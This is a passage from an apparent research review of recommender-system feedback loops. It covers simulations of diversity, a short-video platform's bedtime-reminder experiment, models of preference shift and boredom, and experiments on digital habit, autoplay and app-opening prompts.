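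The simulation covered two years. On each simulated day, each person chose as many items as they had in the real data. The adoption rate was the probability that they took an item from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, they chose for themselves from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they had often chosen before and 20% items new to them. The recommender retrained every month. Barlacchi and colleagues tried eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, with five runs of each combination.

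The Gini coefficient, used here to measure diversity, is 0 when someone's choices are spread evenly over the items they have chosen and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one item. After two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening much more evenly. The effect on Amazon shoppers was mild, and with some recommenders a medium adoption rate made their purchases slightly less even.

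The results for the whole group depended on the recommender and the dataset. In the Amazon simulation, purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. For example, when its adoption rose from 20% to 80%, coffee sales increased by 36% and sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between shoppers' purchases. In the Last.fm simulation, the changes were much smaller, and the most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it.

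Over the course of each simulation, individuals' choices became less even month after month, with every recommender and at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory". Four months earlier, many of the same researchers had found that the loop broadened individual purchases while concentrating demand overall (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*).

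The word "illusory" goes too far. Choices narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that narrowing. A likelier cause is the rule that people choosing for themselves draw 40% of their options from things they have often chosen before. Finding the effect of recommendations requires comparing different adoption rates at the same point in time, and choices are still more even when adoption is higher.

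The measure also covers only the items a person has chosen, so someone who buys two products once each scores 0, as does someone who buys fifty. A shopper who buys ten products once each and then buys one of them eleven more times goes from 0 to 0.47, even though the range of products is the same. Part of the narrowing over time may therefore come from ordinary repeat purchases, such as buying coffee every month.

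Neither simulation can show whether the loop makes people use a platform more. Chaney and colleagues had every user choose exactly one item per round, and Barlacchi and colleagues copied the number of choices from the real data, so the quality of the recommendations could not affect how long users stayed or whether they left. Testing whether the loop increases use requires real users.

### The bedtime-reminder experiment

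*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user is served about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app. Like X, the platform ranks items by a weighted sum of predicted actions.

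In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Most lasted less than thirty seconds. The platform presented the campaign as a contribution to users' wellbeing and also used it as an experiment. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group, and from 29 April to 6 May it raised the scores of the reminders for that group:

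Score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b* × 1{treated user, between 1 and 5 a.m., no reminder seen yet}

*f* is the ordinary score, and *b* is a positive constant that the platform has not disclosed. The expression in braces equals 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it, and it stopped once the user received one. Each treated user therefore got at most one boosted video, out of the roughly 3,200 that a typical user receives in eight days.

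Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls, all active on the first day. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group. Their total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app.

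These figures average the effect over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who received one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues divided the difference in use by the difference in exposure, which was about 16 percentage points. This gives an increase of 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use.

The 93% figure expresses the increase as a share of average late-night use across the whole sample, including the roughly one third who never opened the app at night during the experiment. Anyone who received a boosted reminder was on the app after 1 a.m., so they probably already used it at night more than average. Relative to their own usual late-night use, the increase was probably much smaller.

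The effect outlasted the campaign. The table shows the difference between the treated and control groups in the campaign week (week 0) and the eight weeks after it. These figures come from a separate weekly analysis, so the week 0 figures differ slightly from those above.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 3 | +6.02% | +0.97% |
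| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 5 | +4.41% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 7 | +4.15% | no clear difference |
| 8 | +3.60% | no clear difference |

The late-night effect is statistically strong in every week. The evidence on total use is weaker. In weeks 1, 2 and 6 the difference is significant only at the loose 10% level, and from week 7 it can't be distinguished from zero.

Several checks support the conclusion that the boost caused the increase. The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before the experiment. During the experiment, 68,520 people never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., so they could not have received a boosted video. Among them, the treated and control groups saw reminders equally often and spent the same amount of time on the app. Live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, also showed no change.

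Luo and colleagues also looked at people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Their total use did not change, but their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group. This difference is also significant only at the 10% level, but the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people who weren't in the habit of staying up.

### Why a temporary boost might last

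Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they wanted. Because it showed them little, it collected little evidence of their interest, as with the cooking clips. In their account, the reminders forced the system to explore. It learned from people's responses, adjusted their feeds, and kept recommending related videos after the boost ended.

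Their mathematical model adds an "inaction zone", a range within which new evidence is too weak to change the recommendations. Let *m* be the system's estimate of the ideal share of celebrity content in a user's feed and *θ* the true ideal share. After a period of feedback, the estimate becomes:

New estimate = (1 − *ω*) × *m* + *ω* × *θ*

The number *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feedback is more informative. The platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold, which represents the cost of updating.

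Suppose *m* is 0.2, *θ* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. If ordinary feedback has an *ω* of 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.23. That change is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises *ω* to 0.4, the estimate moves to 0.32 and the feed changes. In the model, people use the platform more when the feed is closer to their ideal, so a temporary boost can produce a lasting increase in use.

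The threshold is a simplification that Luo and colleagues don't claim to have measured, and their argument doesn't depend on it. In the football example, the system has no threshold and still gets stuck, because it stops learning about anything it no longer shows.

The timing is harder to fit to the model. In the model, the system updates only after the campaign, but the feeds had already changed during the campaign week, when the increase in use was also largest. Fast updates could explain this, since a system that reads recent behaviour at every request, as SONA does, can react within minutes. If so, the experiment does not cleanly separate the period when users responded from a later one when the system learned from them.

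### What changed in the feeds

Luo and colleagues could not inspect the recommender's internal estimates, so they inferred the updates by comparing the shares of 38 categories in the feeds of treated and control users. The changes in the table below are relative to the control group, so a 3.85% increase in the share of games, which was 3.92% of the feed, adds about 0.15 percentage points. The last column shows the change in the response rate, which is the proportion of recommended videos that people played.

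| Category | Share of feed, control group | Change in share, campaign week | Change in share, weeks 1–8 | Change in response rate, campaign week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% | +1.26% |
| Astrology and fortune-telling | 0.18% | +2.95% | +3.03% | +2.78% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% | +1.50% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% | +1.18% |
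| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% | +1.37% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.14% | −0.94% | +0.39% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% | no clear change |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% | +0.80% |

The categories that gained the most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the experiment. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had updated its estimates of users' interests and extended the change to related subjects. If they are right, this is also an example of a ranking objective that ignores content but still favours some subjects over others. News and books lost part of their share although the ranking formula has no term for either.

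Yet celebrity content gained less than games, astrology or anime, and most of its gain disappeared after the campaign. A 0.58% increase in a share of 2.03% is about one extra celebrity video in every 8,500 videos. If the system had mainly learned that these users wanted more celebrities, that category would probably have gained the most.

### Other explanations

The lasting increase could also have come from the users. The reminders might have persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, or attracted attention because they were new. Luo and colleagues reply that such effects should fade quickly and stay close to the reminders, whereas the increase lasted for weeks and extended to many categories. Novelty looks unlikely, since one short video can't stay new for two months. Persuasion is harder to dismiss on timing alone, because the late-night effect did fade, halving in the first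 week after the campaign and falling to about a quarter of its original size by week 8.

Advertising is a more serious rival. A friendly message from a famous singer might make people more interested in celebrities and related subjects, and advertising can have lasting effects. To test this, Luo and colleagues split what people played into two parts:

Videos played = videos recommended × response rate

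The system controls how many videos of each kind it recommends, while the response rate depends more on the user. Response rates rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to how closely the category was connected to celebrities, but the changes in what the system recommended did follow that connection. If the reminders had worked as advertising for celebrity content, response rates should have risen most in related categories.

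This counts against advertising for celebrities in particular, but the test is weaker than it looks. Finding a statistically significant relation for recommendations and not for response rates doesn't show that the two relations differ. With only 38 categories, a moderate relation could easily go undetected.

Luo and colleagues suggest that response rates rose generally because the system became better at choosing particular videos within each category. But the reminders may instead have made people fonder of the platform as a whole, so that they played more of everything. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule this out, but they note that viewing of live broadcasts didn't change and that one video is very little advertising. The second point also counts against their own explanation, since one video is very little training data about a user who receives 400 a day.

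A habit of staying up later could also explain much of the pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's existing viewing instead of changing the mix of subjects. But the platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, and people may want different things at two in the morning than at noon. If games and anime do better at night and civic news does better during the day, extra late-night viewing would shift the daily totals towards games and anime without any change in the system's estimate of anyone's tastes. The figures cover whole days, so they can't rule this out. Comparing what treated and control users saw at the same hour would help test it.

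A better test would divide the treated users at random and exclude one half's campaign-week responses from the system's training data and user histories. Both halves would have seen the reminders, so any lasting difference between them would come from the system's learning. Without such a comparison, the experiment gives strong evidence that a brief change to the ranking increased late-night use for at least two months, and weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was the reason.

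### Differences between users, and effects on the control group

If the campaign worked by giving the system data on neglected interests, it should have had more effect on users whose interests the system had predicted poorly. Luo and colleagues couldn't observe those prediction errors, so they divided users into five equal groups by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them in the week before. They expected the largest changes in the middle groups. Presumably the system had correctly predicted that the top group liked celebrities and that the bottom group didn't, and its predictions for the other groups were less certain.

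The estimates follow this pattern. The share of celebrity content in the feed barely changed for the group that had been getting the most of it (−0.05%), rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the next two groups, and rose by 0.62% in each of the last two. But none of the differences from the top group is statistically significant, so the pattern could be due to chance. The cooking clips example could also support a different prediction, that the people who had been getting the least celebrity content would benefit most from exploration, because a system that never shows someone a subject can predict their interest in it with high confidence and still be wrong.

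The campaign may also have affected the control group. The platform trains shared parts of its model on everyone's behaviour, so treated users' behaviour could have changed other people's recommendations. Videos that became popular with treated users could also have risen in everyone's ranking. If these effects moved the control group in the same direction as the treatment group, the comparison understates the campaign's effect, so Luo and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the understatement to be small because only 10% of users were treated and a person's recommendations depend mostly on their own history.

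The same leak can affect a company's ordinary A/B tests. When two versions of a recommender share a pool of data, each trains partly on behaviour that the other produced. If one version explores more, only its results suffer when it shows people things they don't like, but both versions improve from the data it gathers. The test can then make exploration look less worthwhile than it is, and a company that follows the result will keep the version that explores less.

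## How repeated exposure changes interests and habits

In the football and cooking example, the user's tastes stayed fixed and only the system's estimates of them changed. People's tastes also change in response to what they see. Someone with no interest in cooking in January may become interested by March because cooking videos kept appearing in her feed. This is called a preference shift. Even a system that always measured her tastes perfectly would have helped to change them. She may also open the app more often out of habit, without any change in what she likes.

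### Interest that reinforces itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study preference shift with a simple model. Let *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*) be a user's interest in item *a* after *t* steps. An item can be one video or a whole category, such as cooking. Interest can be any number, positive if the item appeals to her and negative if it doesn't, and it determines how likely she is to click:

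P(click) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*μ*</sup>)

This S-shaped function, called a sigmoid, gives 50% for an interest of 0, 88% for 2 and 12% for −2. In the version that Jiang and colleagues simulate, each showing then changes her interest by a small amount *δ*:

*μ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *δ* if she clicks, and *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *δ* if she doesn't

Suppose *δ* is 0.01. At an interest of 0.2, she clicks 55% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by 0.001 on average. At an interest of 2, the average gain is more than seven times as large because she clicks nearly every time. Below zero, she refuses more often than she clicks, so her interest tends to fall. Neither equation depends on what *a* is about.

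Jiang and colleagues ask when interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began, which they call degeneracy. They measure the distance ‖*μ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>‖ between all of the user's current interests and her original ones, and define two versions:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖*μ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>‖ = ∞. The distance passes every limit sooner or later, but it may shrink again afterwards.
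- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖*μ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>‖ = ∞. The distance passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it.

Both theorems concern an item that the system shows infinitely many times. The first establishes weak degeneracy. Apart from a technical continuity condition, it requires only that there be some level of interest *μ*° at or above which a showing has some chance of raising interest, and at or below which it has some chance of lowering it. The second establishes strong degeneracy if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size and, for some *ε* > 0, the average step is greater than *ε* when interest is high enough and less than −*ε* when it is low enough. Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The click rule with *δ* = 0.01 meets these conditions, since the average step passes 0.005 at an interest of about 1.1.

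Only strong degeneracy describes something that could happen to a person, because weak degeneracy can take far too long. Suppose *δ* is −0.01, so that each click slightly lowers a user's interest and each refusal slightly raises it. High interest leads to clicks and low interest leads to refusals, so her interest usually stays near zero. The first theorem still applies, because a long enough run of unlikely responses can move her interest any distance from zero. But reaching an interest of even 1 would typically take more than a billion billion showings.

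### When interest runs away and when it settles

A version without chance is easier to follow. Let each showing change interest by a fixed rule:

*μ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 + *k*) *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

If *k* is not zero, interest has a balance point at −*b*/*k*, where it does not change. Interest moves away from that point exponentially if *k* is positive, and towards it if *k* is between −2 and 0. The table shows the results of applying four such rules for 50 showings.

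| Rule | Starting interest | Interest after 50 showings | Click probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05*μ* | 0.2 | 2.29 | 55% → 91% |
| 1.05*μ* | −0.2 | −2.29 | 45% → 9% |
| 0.95*μ* | 0.2 | 0.02 | 55% → 50% |
| 0.95*μ* + 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.86 | 55% → 87% |

The users in the first two rows began almost alike and ended far apart because the rule multiplied the small difference between them by 1.05<sup>50</sup>, or about 11.5. In the last row, interest is levelling off towards a balance point of 2, so it isn't degenerate in either sense, but the user has still gone from clicking about half the time to clicking almost always. Proving that interest can't grow for ever therefore doesn't show that a recommender leaves people's tastes unchanged.

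The system showed the same item every time, so none of this required a recommender to choose anything. In the model, a recommender affects how often each item appears, and therefore how fast interest in it changes.

### How the choice of items changes the speed

Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. They drew the user's starting interests at random between −1 and 1 and each item's *δ* between −0.01 and 0.01. They averaged 30 runs for each of five recommenders, listed here by how fast they changed the user's interests, fastest first.

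| Recommender | How it chooses the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows each item's *δ* and shows the five largest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far, and shows the five highest draws |
| Upper confidence bound | Adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown, and tries unshown items first |
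| Random | Picks by chance |

Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. The oracle makes no errors about the user's tastes, so the selective-data problems described in the previous section don't affect it. It still changed those tastes faster than the two systems that had to learn from clicks.

In the cooking example, exploration corrected a wrong estimate of a fixed taste, but when tastes can change, it may also find items that change them. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's ranking, smaller amounts made interests drift faster. Without noise, the oracle tends to stay with whatever the user liked at the start, so an item that starts lower but has a larger *δ* may never be shown. Noise can get such an item shown, and once the user has clicked on it often enough, it stays at the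 top without further noise. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again because the system spread its showings across more items.

The most effective remedy in the simulation was to keep adding new items and exploring at random, so that no item came up too often. When the pool grew by five items per step, the random recommender and both learning systems stopped the drift, but the two oracles did not. Large platforms add videos constantly but add new subjects far more slowly, so the pool hardly grows if an "item" is a subject such as cooking rather than a single video.

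In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, about half of the items have a negative *δ*, and interest in those settles near zero. Their paper wrongly says that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. Their optimal oracle chooses by *δ* alone, so it will keep showing an item even as the user's interest in it falls, and in their results interests diverge in both directions. It therefore may not maximise clicks in the long run, although they describe it as doing so. The five recommenders are ranked by how much they change the user, and the one that changes her most is not necessarily the one that keeps her clicking. A later section covers systems that gain by causing such changes.

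### Boredom

The model lets an interest in cooking grow without limit, which nobody's does. This matters little mathematically, because an interest of 5 already means clicking 99% of the time, so further growth barely changes behaviour. Jiang and colleagues also show that their results still hold if interest has to stay within fixed bounds. However, their measure of speed includes a lot of movement that no one could observe, such as from 5 to 50. Unlimited growth is a bigger problem as a description of people, who get tired of things.

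The mere exposure effect, studied in psychology, is the tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly. *Ex2Vec* (2023) explains that liking rises and then falls with repetition, following an upside-down U, because early repetitions let a listener notice details she missed at first and later ones bore her. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models mere exposure mathematically, along with operant conditioning, in which rewards shape later behaviour, and hedonic adaptation, in which people drift back to a baseline. These effects change preferences in different ways, so a designer who assumes the wrong one will mispredict how users' preferences change.

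Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model boredom that wears off. A user's response to an item falls with each consecutive showing and recovers while the system shows something else. As a simple example, suppose a user watches a cooking clip with probability 0.7 − 0.1*s*, where *s* measures how much cooking content she has seen recently. If the system shows a cooking clip, *s* becomes 0.8(*s* + 1), and if it shows something else, *s* becomes 0.8*s*.

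If the system shows her only cooking, *s* ends up at 4 and she watches 30% of the clips. If it alternates cooking with chess, which she likes just as much, *s* is only about 1.8 when each clip arrives, and she watches 52%. Even if her fresh interest in chess were 0.5 instead of 0.7, she would watch an average of 42% with alternation. Boredom therefore prevents the feed from running away towards a single subject, but a system that varies the feed can still hold her attention. Liu and colleagues prove that picking the best item of the moment is the best policy when every item loses and regains its appeal in the same predictable way. When items differ, the system has to plan ahead, for instance by resting a favourite before she tires of it.

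### Tastes that take years

Repeated exposure can also produce both appreciation and boredom, over longer periods than a platform measures. Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises his model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity and then falls. A platform that measures only engagement can't determine whether a low response means that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet. His example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. He argues that a system testing it on disco listeners in 1978 would have dropped it within weeks.

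Knight distinguishes two errors. A platform may account for familiarity but plan only a few months ahead, so it explores too little. Or it may treat responses as a sign of fixed quality and ignore how its own recommendations shape them. Its predictions then become self-confirming. For example, it predicts that listeners will tire of a song quickly, plays the song so often that they do, and records the forecast as accurate. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in the second case exploration eventually falls to zero. The system can end up alternating between a good item it has overplayed and a poor one, without detecting that a break would restore the good item's appeal.

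In Knight's model, moderate prediction errors increase listeners' enjoyment in the long run, because they give people a break from their favourites and time to come to like unfamiliar styles. Large errors reduce enjoyment. Noise in Jiang and colleagues' simulation works the same way, with accidental showings creating interests that would not otherwise have formed. Knight counts these new interests as a gain, while Jiang and colleagues count them as drift. Knight's evidence is also mathematical, backed by a thousand simulated trials, and testing the full cycle would take an experiment lasting a decade or two.

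### Users who push back

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who is pulled towards her original opinion and can stop clicking. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, hers starts at 0, and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. If we ignore the influence of friends, which the full model includes, each click might set her new opinion to 40% of her original one, 30% of her current one and 30% of the content's. With repeated clicks, her opinion moves from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.39, and levels off at about 0.43, a large shift that still falls short of the content's position.

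If the user refuses to click, only her original and current opinions count, and her opinion falls from 0.43 to 0.18 and then 0.08. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, she cuts her probability of clicking by a fixed factor whenever her opinion has drifted past a tolerance. They prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her starting opinion, this probability falls to zero and the platform stops influencing her directly.

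This is a reason to expect limits on drift, but the rule depends on her remembering what she used to think and noticing the difference, which is hard when the change takes months. Her probability of clicking also never recovers in the model, even after her opinion has returned to where it began. A real user might well start clicking again at that point.

### Why logs can't settle it

These models differ on whether interest keeps growing, levels off or reverses, and it is hard to tell from behaviour logs which is right. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with both became less diverse over time, as we would expect if exposure reinforced interest.

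A recommender could also produce this narrowing by itself. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) fitted a matrix factorisation model to MovieLens ratings, recommended films to simulated users, added the results to the data and fitted the model again. They measured diversity as the average distance between films, based on scores for more than a thousand descriptive tags, such as "futuristic". This average fell from 6.75 before the recommendations to 6.30 after ten rounds. By round 40, one user whose recommendations had ranged widely was getting mostly science fiction and war films. The simulated users had no tastes of their own that could have changed. They accepted every film and gave it exactly the rating that the system predicted. Real people reject some recommendations, so the simulation probably exaggerates the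 narrowing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty as a limitation of their own work: interest cannot be observed directly, and studying it requires some measure other than the clicks it is supposed to explain.

### Habit without a change of taste

People can start using an app more without liking its content more than before. When using it today increases their demand for it tomorrow, economists call this habit formation. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which lead people to use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

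Their model has a stock of habit *s*, which grows with use and decays with time. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is use in period *t*, and *ρ* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, then:

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ρ*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

This is the rule from the boredom example with the opposite effect. There, recent exposure lowered the next response, and here it raises the next period's use. For someone who ignores the future effects of today's use, the model gives:

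*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*ξ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ* + *ζs*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (−*η*)

Here *ξ* is the ordinary appeal of the apps, *p* is the price of using them, and *ζ* is the strength of habit. The number *η* is negative and determines how quickly extra use loses its value. The term *γ* is temptation, which counts when a person chooses but not when they plan ahead. Like the click model, the equation has no term for content.

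Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media. Every five seconds, an app called Phone Dashboard recorded which app was on the screen. The researchers studied total time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

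A quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they learned of this three weeks in advance. Separately, 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately.

While the payments lasted, the paid group used the six kinds of app for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, so the reduction was not purely a temporary response to the money.

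The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set ones that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. These choices are hard to explain if people were already using their phones as much as they wanted to.

Participants also predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately, so they seem to have known about their habits. But they barely cut their use during the three weeks between the announcement and the first payment, even though doing so would have made the later cuts easier. Their response was about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

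### From 16% to 31%

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. That is more than twice the 22 minutes they measured with the limits, and the difference comes from habit. Temptation adds some use now, which strengthens the habit, and the stronger habit adds more use later.

The payment results allow a rough check. Suppose each unit of habit stock adds *m* minutes of use. A drop of 56 minutes in one period then lowers the next period's stock by 56*ρ* and its use by 56*ρm*. Use fell by 19 minutes in that next period, so *ρm* is about 0.34. The later drop of 12 minutes implies that *ρ* is about 0.29. With these values, a permanent cut of 22 minutes in temptation lowers long-run use by 22 / (1 − 0.34/0.71), or about 42 minutes. This is in the same range as the full estimate of 48 minutes, which uses more of the data and allows for people who partly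 anticipate their habits.

Unlike the measured 16%, the 31% is a calculation about a long run that nobody observed. It depends on assumptions, such as that a habit fades by the same proportion in every period. Some of these are cautious, including the assumption that the limits removed self-control problems completely. Other aspects of the experiment probably enlarged the effects. For example, the surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and merely offering the limits would presumably have had a smaller effect.

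There are also several possible reasons why people kept using the apps less after the payments ended. Someone paid to use Instagram less might turn off its notifications and never turn them back on. The recommender could also contribute, because a person who stays away for three weeks gives it fewer and older records to learn from. If her feed is duller when she returns, she will use it less, even if her habit hasn't weakened in the ordinary sense. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what was on it, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also counted time in web browsers, much of which involves no recommender.

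*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisited the results six years later, kept the estimate that self-control problems account for about a third of use, but reported that the amount varied widely between participants. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief notes that the data predate most of the growth in short-form video, and that participants were adults with an average age of 34. Reweighting the sample to resemble the national population raises the estimate.

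### Autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications

Daily time spent in an app is the number of visits multiplied by their average length, and the app's design can affect both. During a visit, the end of each video is a chance to stop, but autoplay starts the next one unless the viewer acts, so inattention or tiredness keeps the visit going. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where readers once had to choose to load more. Between visits, notifications prompt people to open an app they weren't thinking about.

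A small increase in the chance that a viewer continues to another video can lengthen visits substantially. If that chance is *q* after each video, the average visit lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos. Raising *q* from 80% to 85% lengthens the average visit from 5 videos to about 6.7, an increase of a third, even if neither the videos nor the predictions improve.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested this with 76 regular Netflix users in the United States. Half switched autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and half left it on. Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds. The lead researcher argued in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that this is too short for viewers to reconsider what they came for. With autoplay off, the gap between programmes grew by about 24 seconds. Relative to the control group,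 viewing fell by 21 minutes a day and sessions became 17 minutes shorter. The time between sessions showed no clear change, as expected, because autoplay acts only once someone is watching.

Viewing rose in both groups during the study, probably because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. A difference of 21 minutes is very large for people who had averaged about 50 minutes a day, and with 38 people in each group the true effect could be much smaller. To judge whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length, but those periods overlap so much that they amount to about 16 separate ones. The experiment is still useful for isolating the effect of the interface, because series made up 86% of viewing time and an episode is typically followed by the next one, so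 the ranking had little influence on what played next.

Endless scrolling is harder to test, because researchers outside the companies can't easily make someone's feed end, so they have mostly interrupted the scrolling instead. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) showed 72 people a reminder modelled on TikTok's and Instagram's after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, report that sleepy users in that study were more willing to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it.

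In a week-long study of 104 people, Meinhardt and colleagues compared a pop-up with two interruptions that grew stronger over three and a half minutes, one that made the screen harder to see and one that made the phone vibrate. The pop-up stopped people fastest, especially impulsive ones. But if people didn't stop at once, their opinion of it dropped quickly, while the fading screen kept its ratings for longer. Every participant received interruptions, and the main measure was how soon they stopped afterwards, so we can't tell from the study how much time endless scrolling adds. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues that came closer, by switching off endless scrolling and similar features. It found 21% less distraction, but that isn't a measure of time spent.

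The strongest evidence on opening an app comes from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), an experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes of social media a day. After two weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave each of them one of three prompts for four weeks. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app. Another had to enter how long they planned to stay and got a reminder if they went over. The third saw a question about their reasons and feelings every fifth time they opened an app.

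| Prompt | Daily use | Number of visits | Average visit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-second wait | −36% | −59% | +40% |
| Planned time | −31% | −38% | +27% |

The figures are separate statistical estimates, so multiplying the last two columns doesn't give exactly the first. The occasional question had little effect. Each change is measured against the group's own first two weeks, so a school holiday or exam period could have affected it. But that would presumably have affected the third group too, and that group barely changed.

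Six seconds would hardly deter someone who wants to spend an hour on TikTok, so the loss of more than half of all visits suggests that many of them began with little intention. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, participants abandoned between 13% and 28% of attempts to open an app when a prompt appeared. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the trial, describes the prompts as putting decision points back into habitual use. The average visit grew longer, which may mean that teenagers made up for lost time once they were in. But the average would also rise if they gave up mostly brief checks.

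A notification, by contrast, makes a visit easier to begin. The Danish result makes it plausible that notifications increase visits, but the evidence is indirect, because the prompts added an obstacle to visits while notifications stayed on.

Such features tend to make people feel less in control. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 American users and found that autoplay and recommendations were the main features that undermined their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. Yet 95% of the Netflix participants said before the experiment that they felt in control of how long they watched. Allcott and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't rely on such feelings. Under this test, a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would keep it.

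Viewing time added by the interface also enters the recommender's training data. Several Netflix participants said they used the service as background noise or to fall asleep. If autoplay starts another episode after a viewer has dozed off, a system trained on watch time records that episode as something she chose to watch.

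## When a system gains by changing its users

Recommendations can change people's tastes and habits, and sometimes the change itself raises the system's score. Training can then favour the recommendations that cause the change.

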